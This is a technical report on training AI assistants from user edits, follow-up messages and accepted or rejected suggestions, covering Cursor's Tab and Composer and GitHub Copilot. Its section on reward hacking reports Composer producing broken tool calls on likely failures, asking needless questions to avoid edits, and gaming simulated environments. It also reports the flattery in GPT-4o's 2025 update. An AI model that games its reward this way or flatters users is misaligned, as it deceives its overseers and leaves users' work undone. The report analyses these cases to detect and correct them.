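The researchers adapted the summary and email tasks on which Gao and colleagues had tested CIPHER, again with a language model as the user. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen3 32B edited them, which produced 20,000 records for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The researchers collected each set twice, once with a "strong" user that edited the draft to satisfy every hidden preference and once with a "weak" user that picked some of the preferences each time and ignored the rest. In both cases, they tested the trained models on 200 new documents with the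 strong user.

The table gives the average amount of editing as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better. The last column shows how far each method was from the best one in its worst setting.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
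| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Combined objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

On summaries, imitation helped a good deal when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. On emails, the thoroughness of the edits made little difference. Preference learning gave the best email results with both kinds of user, but on summaries with the strong user it did worse than no training, which the theory does not explain.

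The bandit did not have the lowest cost in any setting. The paper recommends it because its largest gap across settings was smaller than any other method's, but that gap was 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined objective. Results varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the two are tied. A better reason to use either one is that both methods avoided the very bad results of the single objectives. The combined objective is also simpler to run.

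Next, the researchers used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user in the test. The main pattern held. The combined objective was best in three settings and preference learning in the fourth, while the bandit's largest gap was again the smallest of any method's (0.086, compared with 0.096 for the combined objective). The new user had the same hidden preferences as the old one, so the test covers a change in how someone edits but not in what they want. An assistant trained in one company and sold to another would face both changes. None of the tested methods uses written notes, and the researchers leave a study with people to future work.

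### Training on follow-up messages

Most of the evidence about real users comes from chat logs, where people react to an answer by writing another message. A request such as "make it shorter" plays a similar role to an edit, but the user doesn't supply the corrected text, which usually comes from a language model instead.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of such messages helps. They collected answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. One version used the complaint and the other started afresh from the original request. They then trained two smaller models to imitate the new answers, with 20,000 conversations for each run. These are the results for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models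 in return for sharing their logs:

| Training text | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, detailed requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers, complaint ignored | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions, but on detailed requests it left the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The other model, Mistral-7B, scored 51.7 on WildBench when the new answers did not use the complaints and 31.8 when they did.

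Much of what users ask for in a follow-up applies only to them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to imitate the revised recipe learns to give vegan recipes to people who ask for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. Liu and colleagues' method has no such filter, which could explain part of the loss on WildBench.

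Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dispute the claim that the feedback is of little use. In real conversations, a large model's revision fixed the user's problem in 89% of cases when the model was given the feedback and 70% when it was not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to reward changes of style and overlook corrections of substance. This is a serious objection to the first part of Liu and colleagues' study, which used an automatic scorer to compare the new answers. In one set of conversations, the answer that used the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the scorer was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint.

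The evidence for this objection is less firm in real conversations, where the check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is firmer for answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, where kappa was 0.81 and feedback raised the large model's success from 86.3% to 95.6%. The objection is also limited because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. They show that feedback helps a model repair a given answer, whereas the drop on WildBench concerns what a model carries over to other people's requests.

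Two other research groups report gains from training on follow-ups. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also had a model rewrite answers in response to complaints, but they used preference learning, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. During training, they also gave the model a short summary of each user's tastes, which lets it learn that one user wants vegan recipes without applying that preference to everyone.

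An automatic judge with access to the user's history compared the models' answers with the original ChatGPT answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored the complaints and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used them, so using the complaints added about 6 of the 20 points gained. In a study with ten people, the trained model won 72.6% of comparisons with the untrained one. Preference learning also did better than imitating the same rewrites.

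These gains depend heavily on filtering by a reward model, which scores answers automatically. Jin and colleagues used one to discard rewrites that looked worse than the original or were of low quality. Without the filter, the improvement on the user-based test fell from about 23 points to 2.5. If automatic scorers miss the corrections users care about, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, such a filter may discard some of the best examples.

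Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the rewrite and the separate scorer. Their method takes the original answer and asks how likely each token would have been if the model had already known the user's next message, o. For the i-th token of the answer, the training signal is

A(i) = log[π(y(i) | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y(i) | x, earlier tokens)].

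If a user asks for "yes or no" and complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words become less likely when the complaint is in the model's context. Those words get negative values, so training makes them rarer. When the user's next message is on another subject, the values are close to zero and training hardly changes the model.

Training four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback produced mostly modest improvements. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but it lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on the hard questions.

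Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers instead halved its AlpacaEval score, partly because older and weaker models had written some of them. An assistant's records have the same weakness after a model upgrade, because users' edited versions of the old model's drafts may be worse than what the new model would write on its own.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Follow-up messages contain real information about what was wrong with an answer, but a shared model learns the wrong behavior when training treats one person's wish as everyone's. For an email assistant, edits are better than messages in one respect, because the user has written the corrected text. But these four studies used messages, and the study of edits used simulated users, so we don't yet know how well fine-tuning works on edits by real people.

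### Cost per user

Training a separate model for each user requires enough data from that user. The email experiment used 10,000 records. Someone who receives 20 drafts every working day would take about two years to produce that many, and their preferences could change in the meantime.

Far fewer may be enough. In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model adapted to a simulated user's style within 200 interactions, after which a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 95% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted again. But this user had one clear style and responded every time, so 200 is probably optimistic for a person who corrects drafts now and then for several different reasons.

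Fine-tuning a model for each user would take a manageable amount of computing time. Each of Liu and colleagues' training runs, on 20,000 conversations, took about two hours on one A100, a graphics processor that data centres use for AI. At the same rate, 500 edits would take three minutes, and one update for each of a million users would take 50,000 processor hours, which is expensive but not unreasonable. The estimate excludes storing and running a million sets of weights and searching for good training settings. In the edit experiments, the researchers tried several settings for each method and set aside 200 edits to choose between them, more than many users would produce in months.

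Most developers would do better to train a few models on pooled edits and use the bandit algorithm to choose one for each user. Each user then needs to supply only enough edits for the algorithm to pick a suitable model. Pooling also improved results when Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 users with the same amount from 10 users. A preference that the pooled models don't cover, such as how a user signs off to one client, can stay in a written note.

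### Whether earlier safety tests still hold

As Gao and colleagues warned, fine-tuning can invalidate earlier safety tests. The penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this, because it limits the average change in what the model writes. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on ordinary emails while becoming more willing to send a confidential file to a stranger.

User feedback can also make a model less safe. Liu and colleagues found that praise in one set of chat logs often came from users thanking the model for complying with requests designed to get round its safety rules. Training that rewards praised answers would strengthen that behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model, and suggest that the developer could add principles to the prompt that the model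 uses to interpret feedback. In their tests of knowledge, writing, maths and coding, training mostly preserved the model's other abilities, but these tests don't show whether the model still refuses requests it should refuse.

A developer can repeat the full set of safety tests before each release of one shared model, but with a million personal models, only automated tests are feasible, and they must be rerun after every update. An email assistant's tests should include requests to disclose private information and incoming messages that contain instructions for the assistant. The developer should also keep the previous weights so it can reverse a bad update.

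## Training continuously on accepted and rejected suggestions

Fine-tuning on stored edits usually happens in rounds, with weeks or months between one model and the next. A developer with enough users can shorten a round to a few hours. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, does this with Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next change. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and later renamed it Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports.)

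Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. Pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a training loop with four steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model to its users.
2. The editor records which suggestions they accept and which they reject.
3. Cursor turns each outcome into a reward and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights.
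4. Cursor releases the adjusted model, and the loop starts again.

One pass takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, though not every request leads to a suggestion.

### Deciding when to show a suggestion

A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict what comes next. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's example gives a reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

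0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 0.25. The average is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

The same construction works for any threshold t. The reward is 1 − t for an acceptance, −t for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing, which gives

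(1 − t) · p − t · (1 − p) = p − t.

Horvitz's rule for LookOut gives the same answer, because his threshold b / (a + b) equals t when the benefit a is 1 − t and the penalty b is t. LookOut calculated p and compared it with the threshold, whereas Tab never has to output a probability. Jain presumes that the model forms some internal estimate of p during training.

The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion can save. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive it for GitHub Copilot:

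t = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to fix an accepted suggestion).

If checking takes 3 seconds, there is no wait, writing takes 20 seconds and fixing takes 8, the threshold is 3 / (20 − 8), or 25%. For an email assistant, suppose the user needs 20 seconds to read a draft, 150 to write the reply unaided and 30 to fix a usable draft. The threshold is then 20 / (150 − 30), so a draft is worth offering if the user would accept more than one in six.

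This reward ignores how much a suggestion contains. If users would accept a seven-line suggestion 40% of the time and its first line alone 80% of the time, the expected reward is 0.15 for the full suggestion and 0.55 for the single line. Training would favour the single line even where the full suggestion saved more work.

Mozannar and colleagues found some evidence of this bias. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for each of 164 short Python problems. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top choice fell within the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 problems, and was a single token on at least 40. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere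 in the code and suggest more, but the company has not published the formula.

### The policy gradient

To raise the average reward J, Cursor needs to know how J changes as it adjusts the model's weights, here called θ. It can't find out how users would respond to every possible suggestion. The policy gradient theorem provides an estimate from the suggestions they did see:

∇J(θ) = average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ).

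- s is the state, meaning the user's code at that moment.
- a is what the model did, which was either a particular suggestion or nothing.
- R(s, a) is the reward.
- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model does a in state s.
- ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each of the weights.

Training adjusts the weights to make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Under Jain's example rewards, a rejection moves the weights a third as strongly as an acceptance. If the model shows no suggestion, the reward is 0 and that request doesn't change the weights.

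Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability q = 0.5 and users accept it 10% of the time. The average reward per request is q · (0.10 − 0.25), which changes with q at a rate of −0.15, so the model should show the suggestion less often. The theorem gives the same rate from the logged data. The derivative of log q is 1/q = 2, and the suggestion appears on half of requests with an average reward of −0.15 each time, so the rate is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.15) = −0.15.

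The calculation works because the frequency q and the factor 1/q cancel. They cancel only if the data is on-policy, meaning that the version of the model being trained also produced the data. Suppose training has lowered q to 0.2, but the log still comes from the old version, where q was 0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × (1 / 0.2) × (−0.15) = −0.375, which is 2.5 times the correct value of −0.15.

A developer could correct for this by weighting each record by 0.2 / 0.5, much as it could reweight answers about rarely offered meeting times. But the weights become erratic as the two versions become less alike, and an old log contains nothing about suggestions that only the new version would make. Cursor instead releases each new version quickly and collects fresh data from it.

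Few developers can copy this. A user who receives 20 email drafts over an eight-hour day accepts or rejects only about five in two hours, so an email assistant would have to pool data from very many users.

### Fewer suggestions, accepted more often

The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is a useful improvement, but it could come mostly from the model learning when to show nothing, without its predictions getting any better.

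GitHub used live acceptance differently when it trained Copilot's next edit suggestions, which have the same purpose as Tab. It first trained a model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model too often suggested no edit, because pull requests don't show the intermediate steps or when to leave the code alone. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked much better, and a small, carefully chosen set worked better than a larger one.

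GitHub then added reinforcement learning, but a large reasoning model provided the reward by grading each suggestion against written criteria, including how easy the change was to read on screen. Academic work on code completion also tends to avoid live feedback. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that researchers mostly derive rewards from reference code, for instance by measuring how closely the model's code matches it.

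At the end, GitHub measured users' reactions to each promising model in an A/B test, giving some users that model and others the current one. The last column below is calculated from the two before it, assuming the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Users hid suggestions | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | −17.5% | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
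| May | −20.0% | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −25.6% | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November releases show the same pattern as Tab. Acceptance rates rose by about a quarter, while the number of accepted suggestions stayed the same or fell slightly.

GitHub's approach is slower. The company tested nearly thirty models over one summer without finding a replacement for the May release. But the model never trains directly on acceptance, so it has less opportunity to exploit that signal, although it may exploit the grader's criteria.

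All these figures come from the companies that sell the products. Neither company gives sample sizes or margins of error for them, and neither shows that programmers finished their work sooner.

### Filtering without retraining

Copilot originally dealt with unwanted suggestions by filtering them out. According to Jain, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

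Mozannar and colleagues tested a more elaborate filter on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 Copilot suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. The filter could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. It would have stopped Copilot from generating about half of the hidden suggestions at all, which saves computing time.

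A stricter filter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, including about a fifth of those that users accepted. Users had rejected 91.3% of the hidden suggestions, but the other 8.7% amounts to 4.6 of every 100 suggestions, and users accepted only 22.5 of every 100. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the acceptance rate would have doubled to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Subtracting the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden gives about 38%.

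No one in the study used the filter, so the study can't show how programmers would have responded to it. GitHub later built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot and reported that such filters raise the acceptance rate.

One practical advantage of a separate filter over retraining is that each user can have their own threshold. Some of GitHub's users wanted fewer interruptions while others wanted constant suggestions, and the company is exploring a version that adjusts to each developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* also finds that personal coding habits help separate accepted suggestions from rejected ones, and proposes a lightweight filter that uses them. The gain may be modest. When Mozannar and colleagues added the programmer's identity to their predictor's inputs, its chance of ranking an accepted suggestion above a rejected one rose only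 from 78.0% to 79.5%.

### What acceptance leaves out

Knowing what the programmer was doing improved predictions far more. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and chose one of twelve activities to describe what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model predicted acceptance correctly 83.6% of the time with these labels, compared with 61.9% without them. An ordinary log doesn't record whether the programmer was reading the suggestion, thinking about something else or looking at documentation, so the reward treats some suggestions as bad when they were only badly timed.

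Acceptance also comes too early to measure quality. The user presses Tab before anyone can find a bug, so code that fails in leap years earns the same +0.75 reward as code that works. The reward also stays the same if the user later deletes the code, as users did with about a quarter of accepted Ansible Lightspeed suggestions. An email assistant would earn full reward for a draft with the wrong time zone if the user sent it without noticing the mistake.

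Rewarding only accepted text that lasts would deal with deletions but not with hidden errors, since a bug that nobody notices also lasts.

### From suggestions to a coding agent

In March 2026, Cursor extended live training to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that most training for such agents takes place in simulated coding environments. These reproduce a computer well, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, adds in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

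In live training, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, and releases it only if the results show no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
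|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two measures are better than acceptance because they capture what users do after seeing the result. But the changes are small, and Cursor doesn't report how many users took part, how uncertain the numbers are, or whether the percentages are relative. The measures are probably also close to the ones Composer was trained on. If so, they show that the training worked as designed, but are weaker evidence that the code improved. The shorter wait may also explain some of the drop in complaints.

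### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Cursor describes two cases in detail.

Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call, so these calls never led to a negative reward. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

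Broken calls could become more likely even though examples containing them were discarded, not rewarded, because the probabilities of everything the model might do add up to 1. When training made failed attempts at hard tasks less likely, something else had to become more likely, and broken calls were the one kind of failure that training never discouraged. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as negative. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

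The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit the number of questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward until the rate stabilised. Cursor has not published the new formula.

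The threshold reward shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit earns +0.75 if the user keeps it and −0.25 if not, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 20% chance of success then earns −0.05 on average, so asking a question always has the higher expected reward. For Tab, a reward of 0 for doing nothing was right because a programmer who sees no suggestion loses nothing, but a question takes up the user's time and leaves the work undone.

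One fix would be to penalise each question. With a penalty of 0.1, the edit is worth attempting when p − 0.25 > −0.1, that is, when p is above 15%. The penalty should reflect how long the question takes to answer, and questions that lead to better edits should earn some reward. Without the penalty or this reward, an email assistant that loses reward for every rewritten draft could learn to answer each request with "What would you like me to say?" This is a mild example of how a system penalised for corrections can learn to avoid being corrected without making fewer mistakes.

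### Whether real users make hacking easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the product collects and processes data. They argue that it also makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users want to get something done and will object when the model cheats, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

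Cursor's own cases support this only in part. Users who ran into broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those records. It noticed the excess questions from a chart of editing rates, which it could also have monitored in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that automated monitoring caught two hacks in simulated training, on tasks where the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API.

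Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

Real users can even cause the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model flatter people, and the ratings contributed to this. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model was slightly off, but good ratings from users in A/B tests persuaded the company to launch it. OpenAI withdrew the update after other users complained.

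Cursor's claim therefore holds for hacks that immediately get in the user's way, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but not for behaviour that users enjoy or can't see, such as flattery or a well-hidden bug. A developer who trains on live feedback should track how often each version edits, asks questions, fails and produces records that the training discards, and should check the reward if any of these rates changes suddenly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring during simulated training, where Cursor found that the model had started to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor also tests whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question.

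### When agents work for hours

Composer usually gets a reaction from the user within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

Clearer feedback on the result doesn't show which step was wrong. A long task can take hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls, and a single reward at the end applies to all of them. If an email agent spends an afternoon rearranging a conference and the user rejects the new schedule, the cause may be one message the agent misread early on. The policy gradient would make every step less likely, including the good ones. This error averages out only over a large number of tasks, and there are fewer tasks to learn from when each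 one takes longer.

Keeping the data on-policy also becomes harder. If Cursor releases a new version every five hours, a task that takes eight hours will end after the version that started it has been replaced. In its simulated training, Cursor reduces this mismatch by loading new weights into the model partway through a task, so at least the later steps come from a recent version.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct single steps in training. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and still finishes the task, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point in the record, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would probably have written with the hint in view. For that step only, it then trains the model to write the same thing without the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a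 similar comparison, with the user's next message in place of the hint. Cursor writes its own hints, which works for an unavailable tool because the mistake is visible in the record, but works less well for a user's preference, which only the user can supply.

Cursor's more recent announcements emphasise constructed tasks. *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about a model Cursor released with SpaceXAI in August 2026, describes training on model-generated data and a wide range of agent tasks, and doesn't mention live feedback. For the next version, Grok 4.7, Cursor gave more weight to problems that take many hours. Cursor may still be learning from its users, but constructed tasks can supply a reward at any time, without waiting for a user who returns once a day.

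## How an assistant draws the wrong conclusion about its user

An assistant can store a wrong conclusion about its user as easily as a right one, whether in a note or a model's weights. The common mistakes leave different traces in the log and need different fixes, so a developer has to look for each one separately.

### An exception becomes a rule

Suppose a user rejects an early meeting because of a dentist's appointment, and the assistant wrongly infers the rule "no meetings before ten". The log will show that the assistant stopped proposing early meetings after a single rejection.

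A developer can search for rules that are based on a single event and were followed by a change in what the assistant proposes. The assistant should suspend such a rule and test it. If the rule is to avoid early meetings, for example, the assistant should offer an early slot the next time one suits everybody, and restore the rule only if the user turns that down too.

### A rule spreads beyond its scope

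A user regularly shortens the assistant's replies to clients about meeting times, and the assistant concludes that all replies to clients should be short. When a client writes that her business partner has died, it drafts two brisk sentences. If a rule is too broad, the user's edits begin to reverse it, and those edits cluster around one kind of message or recipient. The assistant should exclude those cases from the rule and keep it for the rest, since deleting it would bring back four-paragraph replies about meeting times.

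Several benchmarks measure this kind of over-personalisation, the use of personal information where it doesn't belong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an email assistant. It gave models the stored preferences of ten invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked for 39 kinds of formal message, for instance to a tax official or a court clerk. Annotators had marked which preferences suited which message. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences but also 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between them, applying 89% of the suitable preferences and 86% of the unsuitable ones.

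Instructing the models to apply only suitable preferences greatly reduced the share of unsuitable ones they applied, to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5.2. Both models still applied about 85% or more of the suitable ones. But the benchmark includes only clear cases, in which one can tell from the recipient alone that a joke would be out of place.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on less obvious cases. Each of its 1,227 pairs puts the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one. The models first chose among four ready-made replies, then wrote their own.

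| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
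| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

The scoring is strict. A pair fails if either answer fails, and Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, even though a real user might have welcomed them. Language models wrote the situations and judged the answers. Even so, a preference that appears in both answers at least 71% of the time has too much influence. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share of successful pairs only from 17.9% to 26.8%.

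Better retrieval wouldn't solve this. A relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs, and correctly so, since a coffee preference is always relevant to a question about coffee. The gap between choosing and writing suggests a different fix, which is to decide which rules apply before drafting and leave the others out of the prompt. When Lu and colleagues removed the stored memories, GPT-6 Astra's reliance on the preference in unsuitable situations fell from 67 to 11 on a scale of 100. This shows that a rule has little influence once it is removed from the prompt, though it doesn't prove that the two-step method would work.

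To decide whether a rule applies, the assistant can consider how the user phrased the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes strong rhythms and asks for audio to help them sleep. A person who wanted strong rhythms now would hardly have asked for that. A user who requests "a full account of the dispute for our lawyer" doesn't want three sentences. A method built on this reasoning resolved about 80% of the bad cases that the researchers collected from a commercial assistant. Models rarely reason this way unaided. When a preference was irrelevant to a request, people recognised this 86% of the time and GPT-5 only 12%, although its prompt told it to check.

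More elaborate memory can make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models, now old, with and without memory on 1,700 test items about irrelevant personal details, repetition and excessive agreement. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, and simple retrieval generally did less damage than systems that summarise the user's character. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The median model failed on 53% of cases where a memory from one part of the user's life didn't belong in another, and on 97% of cases where a stored belief could bias an answer that should have been objective. The researchers had searched for cases that provoke failure, so these figures don't show how often users encounter it.

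In all these tests, the assistant was given the user's preferences. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents had to learn them from users' reactions, which is closer to learning from corrections. Four simulated users, based on television characters, each had 99 sessions with an agent over four simulated months. They reacted to how the agent worked but never named the setting they wanted. Agents that kept notes in a file later chose the preferred way of working 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents with no memory and 45.2% for random choice.

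The notes didn't help where a user wanted one thing at work and another in private. Agents with notes got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory, though there were only 18 such preferences. In 26.9% of cases, the agents with notes carried the preference from one context into the other. In a private session, one user asked for one task at a time, and the agent recorded this as a general rule. When the user corrected it at work, it recorded the correction as a narrow exception. The agent treated the context it saw first as the normal one. To avoid this, an assistant can store the context with every correction and, when a correction from another context contradicts a rule, replace the rule with two equal ones, one for each context.

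### A factual correction looks like taste

Suppose an assistant offers a client a meeting on Tuesday, and the user changes it to Thursday because Tuesday is a public holiday in the client's country. The assistant then stores "prefers Thursdays". Waiting for more evidence would not prevent this mistake, because three such corrections in a month with several holidays would look like a pattern.

If an assistant learns a rule about a value, such as a day, a name or a price, and the user soon starts changing that value to others, the rule is probably wrong. Before inferring a preference, the assistant should check each value the user changed against the calendar, the client's messages and other records. If the draft was wrong, the assistant should treat the edit as evidence of a fact about the client or a fault in how it reads the calendar, not a preference.

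### A preference outlives its reason

A user who takes a child to school until the end of term asks for no meetings before ten. In July, the assistant is still refusing early slots, though term has ended. Users who notice this will start making exceptions, often several in a row, to a rule they used to rely on.

Deleting every preference once it reaches a set age would discard many that still hold. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 sustained preferences in records of people's online activity. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. Keeping everything is no better. One memory system that retrieved facts by topic led the model to use an outdated preference in 51.4% of the relevant tests.

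Keeping a summary that the assistant revises helps it track changing preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) traces one simulated user who stopped eating spicy food and pork. An assistant that maintained a summary crossed out both preferences, whereas one that searched old conversations had no way to rank the outdated ones lower. Even with a revised file, agents tested by Li and colleagues chose correctly both before and after a preference changed in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents without memory.

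The most reliable fix is to store the reason with the rule whenever the user gives one. The reason in "No meetings before ten, because of the school run" stops applying when the school holidays start, and the assistant may be able to find that date in the calendar. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this ability to infer a new preference from an event before the user mentions it. This inference is still a guess, so the assistant should ask in July whether early meetings are possible again.

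### A shared model applies the majority's taste

Suppose 80% of users keep the opening "I hope you're well" and 20% always delete it. A shared model that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by always including it, which satisfies 80% of users. Including it in a random 80% of drafts would satisfy only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving everyone what most users want, and the overall acceptance rate looks good.

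Some users' personal preferences are visible only in their individual records, which show them deleting the same phrase week after week. A developer should look at results user by user and keep these preferences out of the shared training. The developer can then use a note to instruct the model to leave the phrase out for that user.

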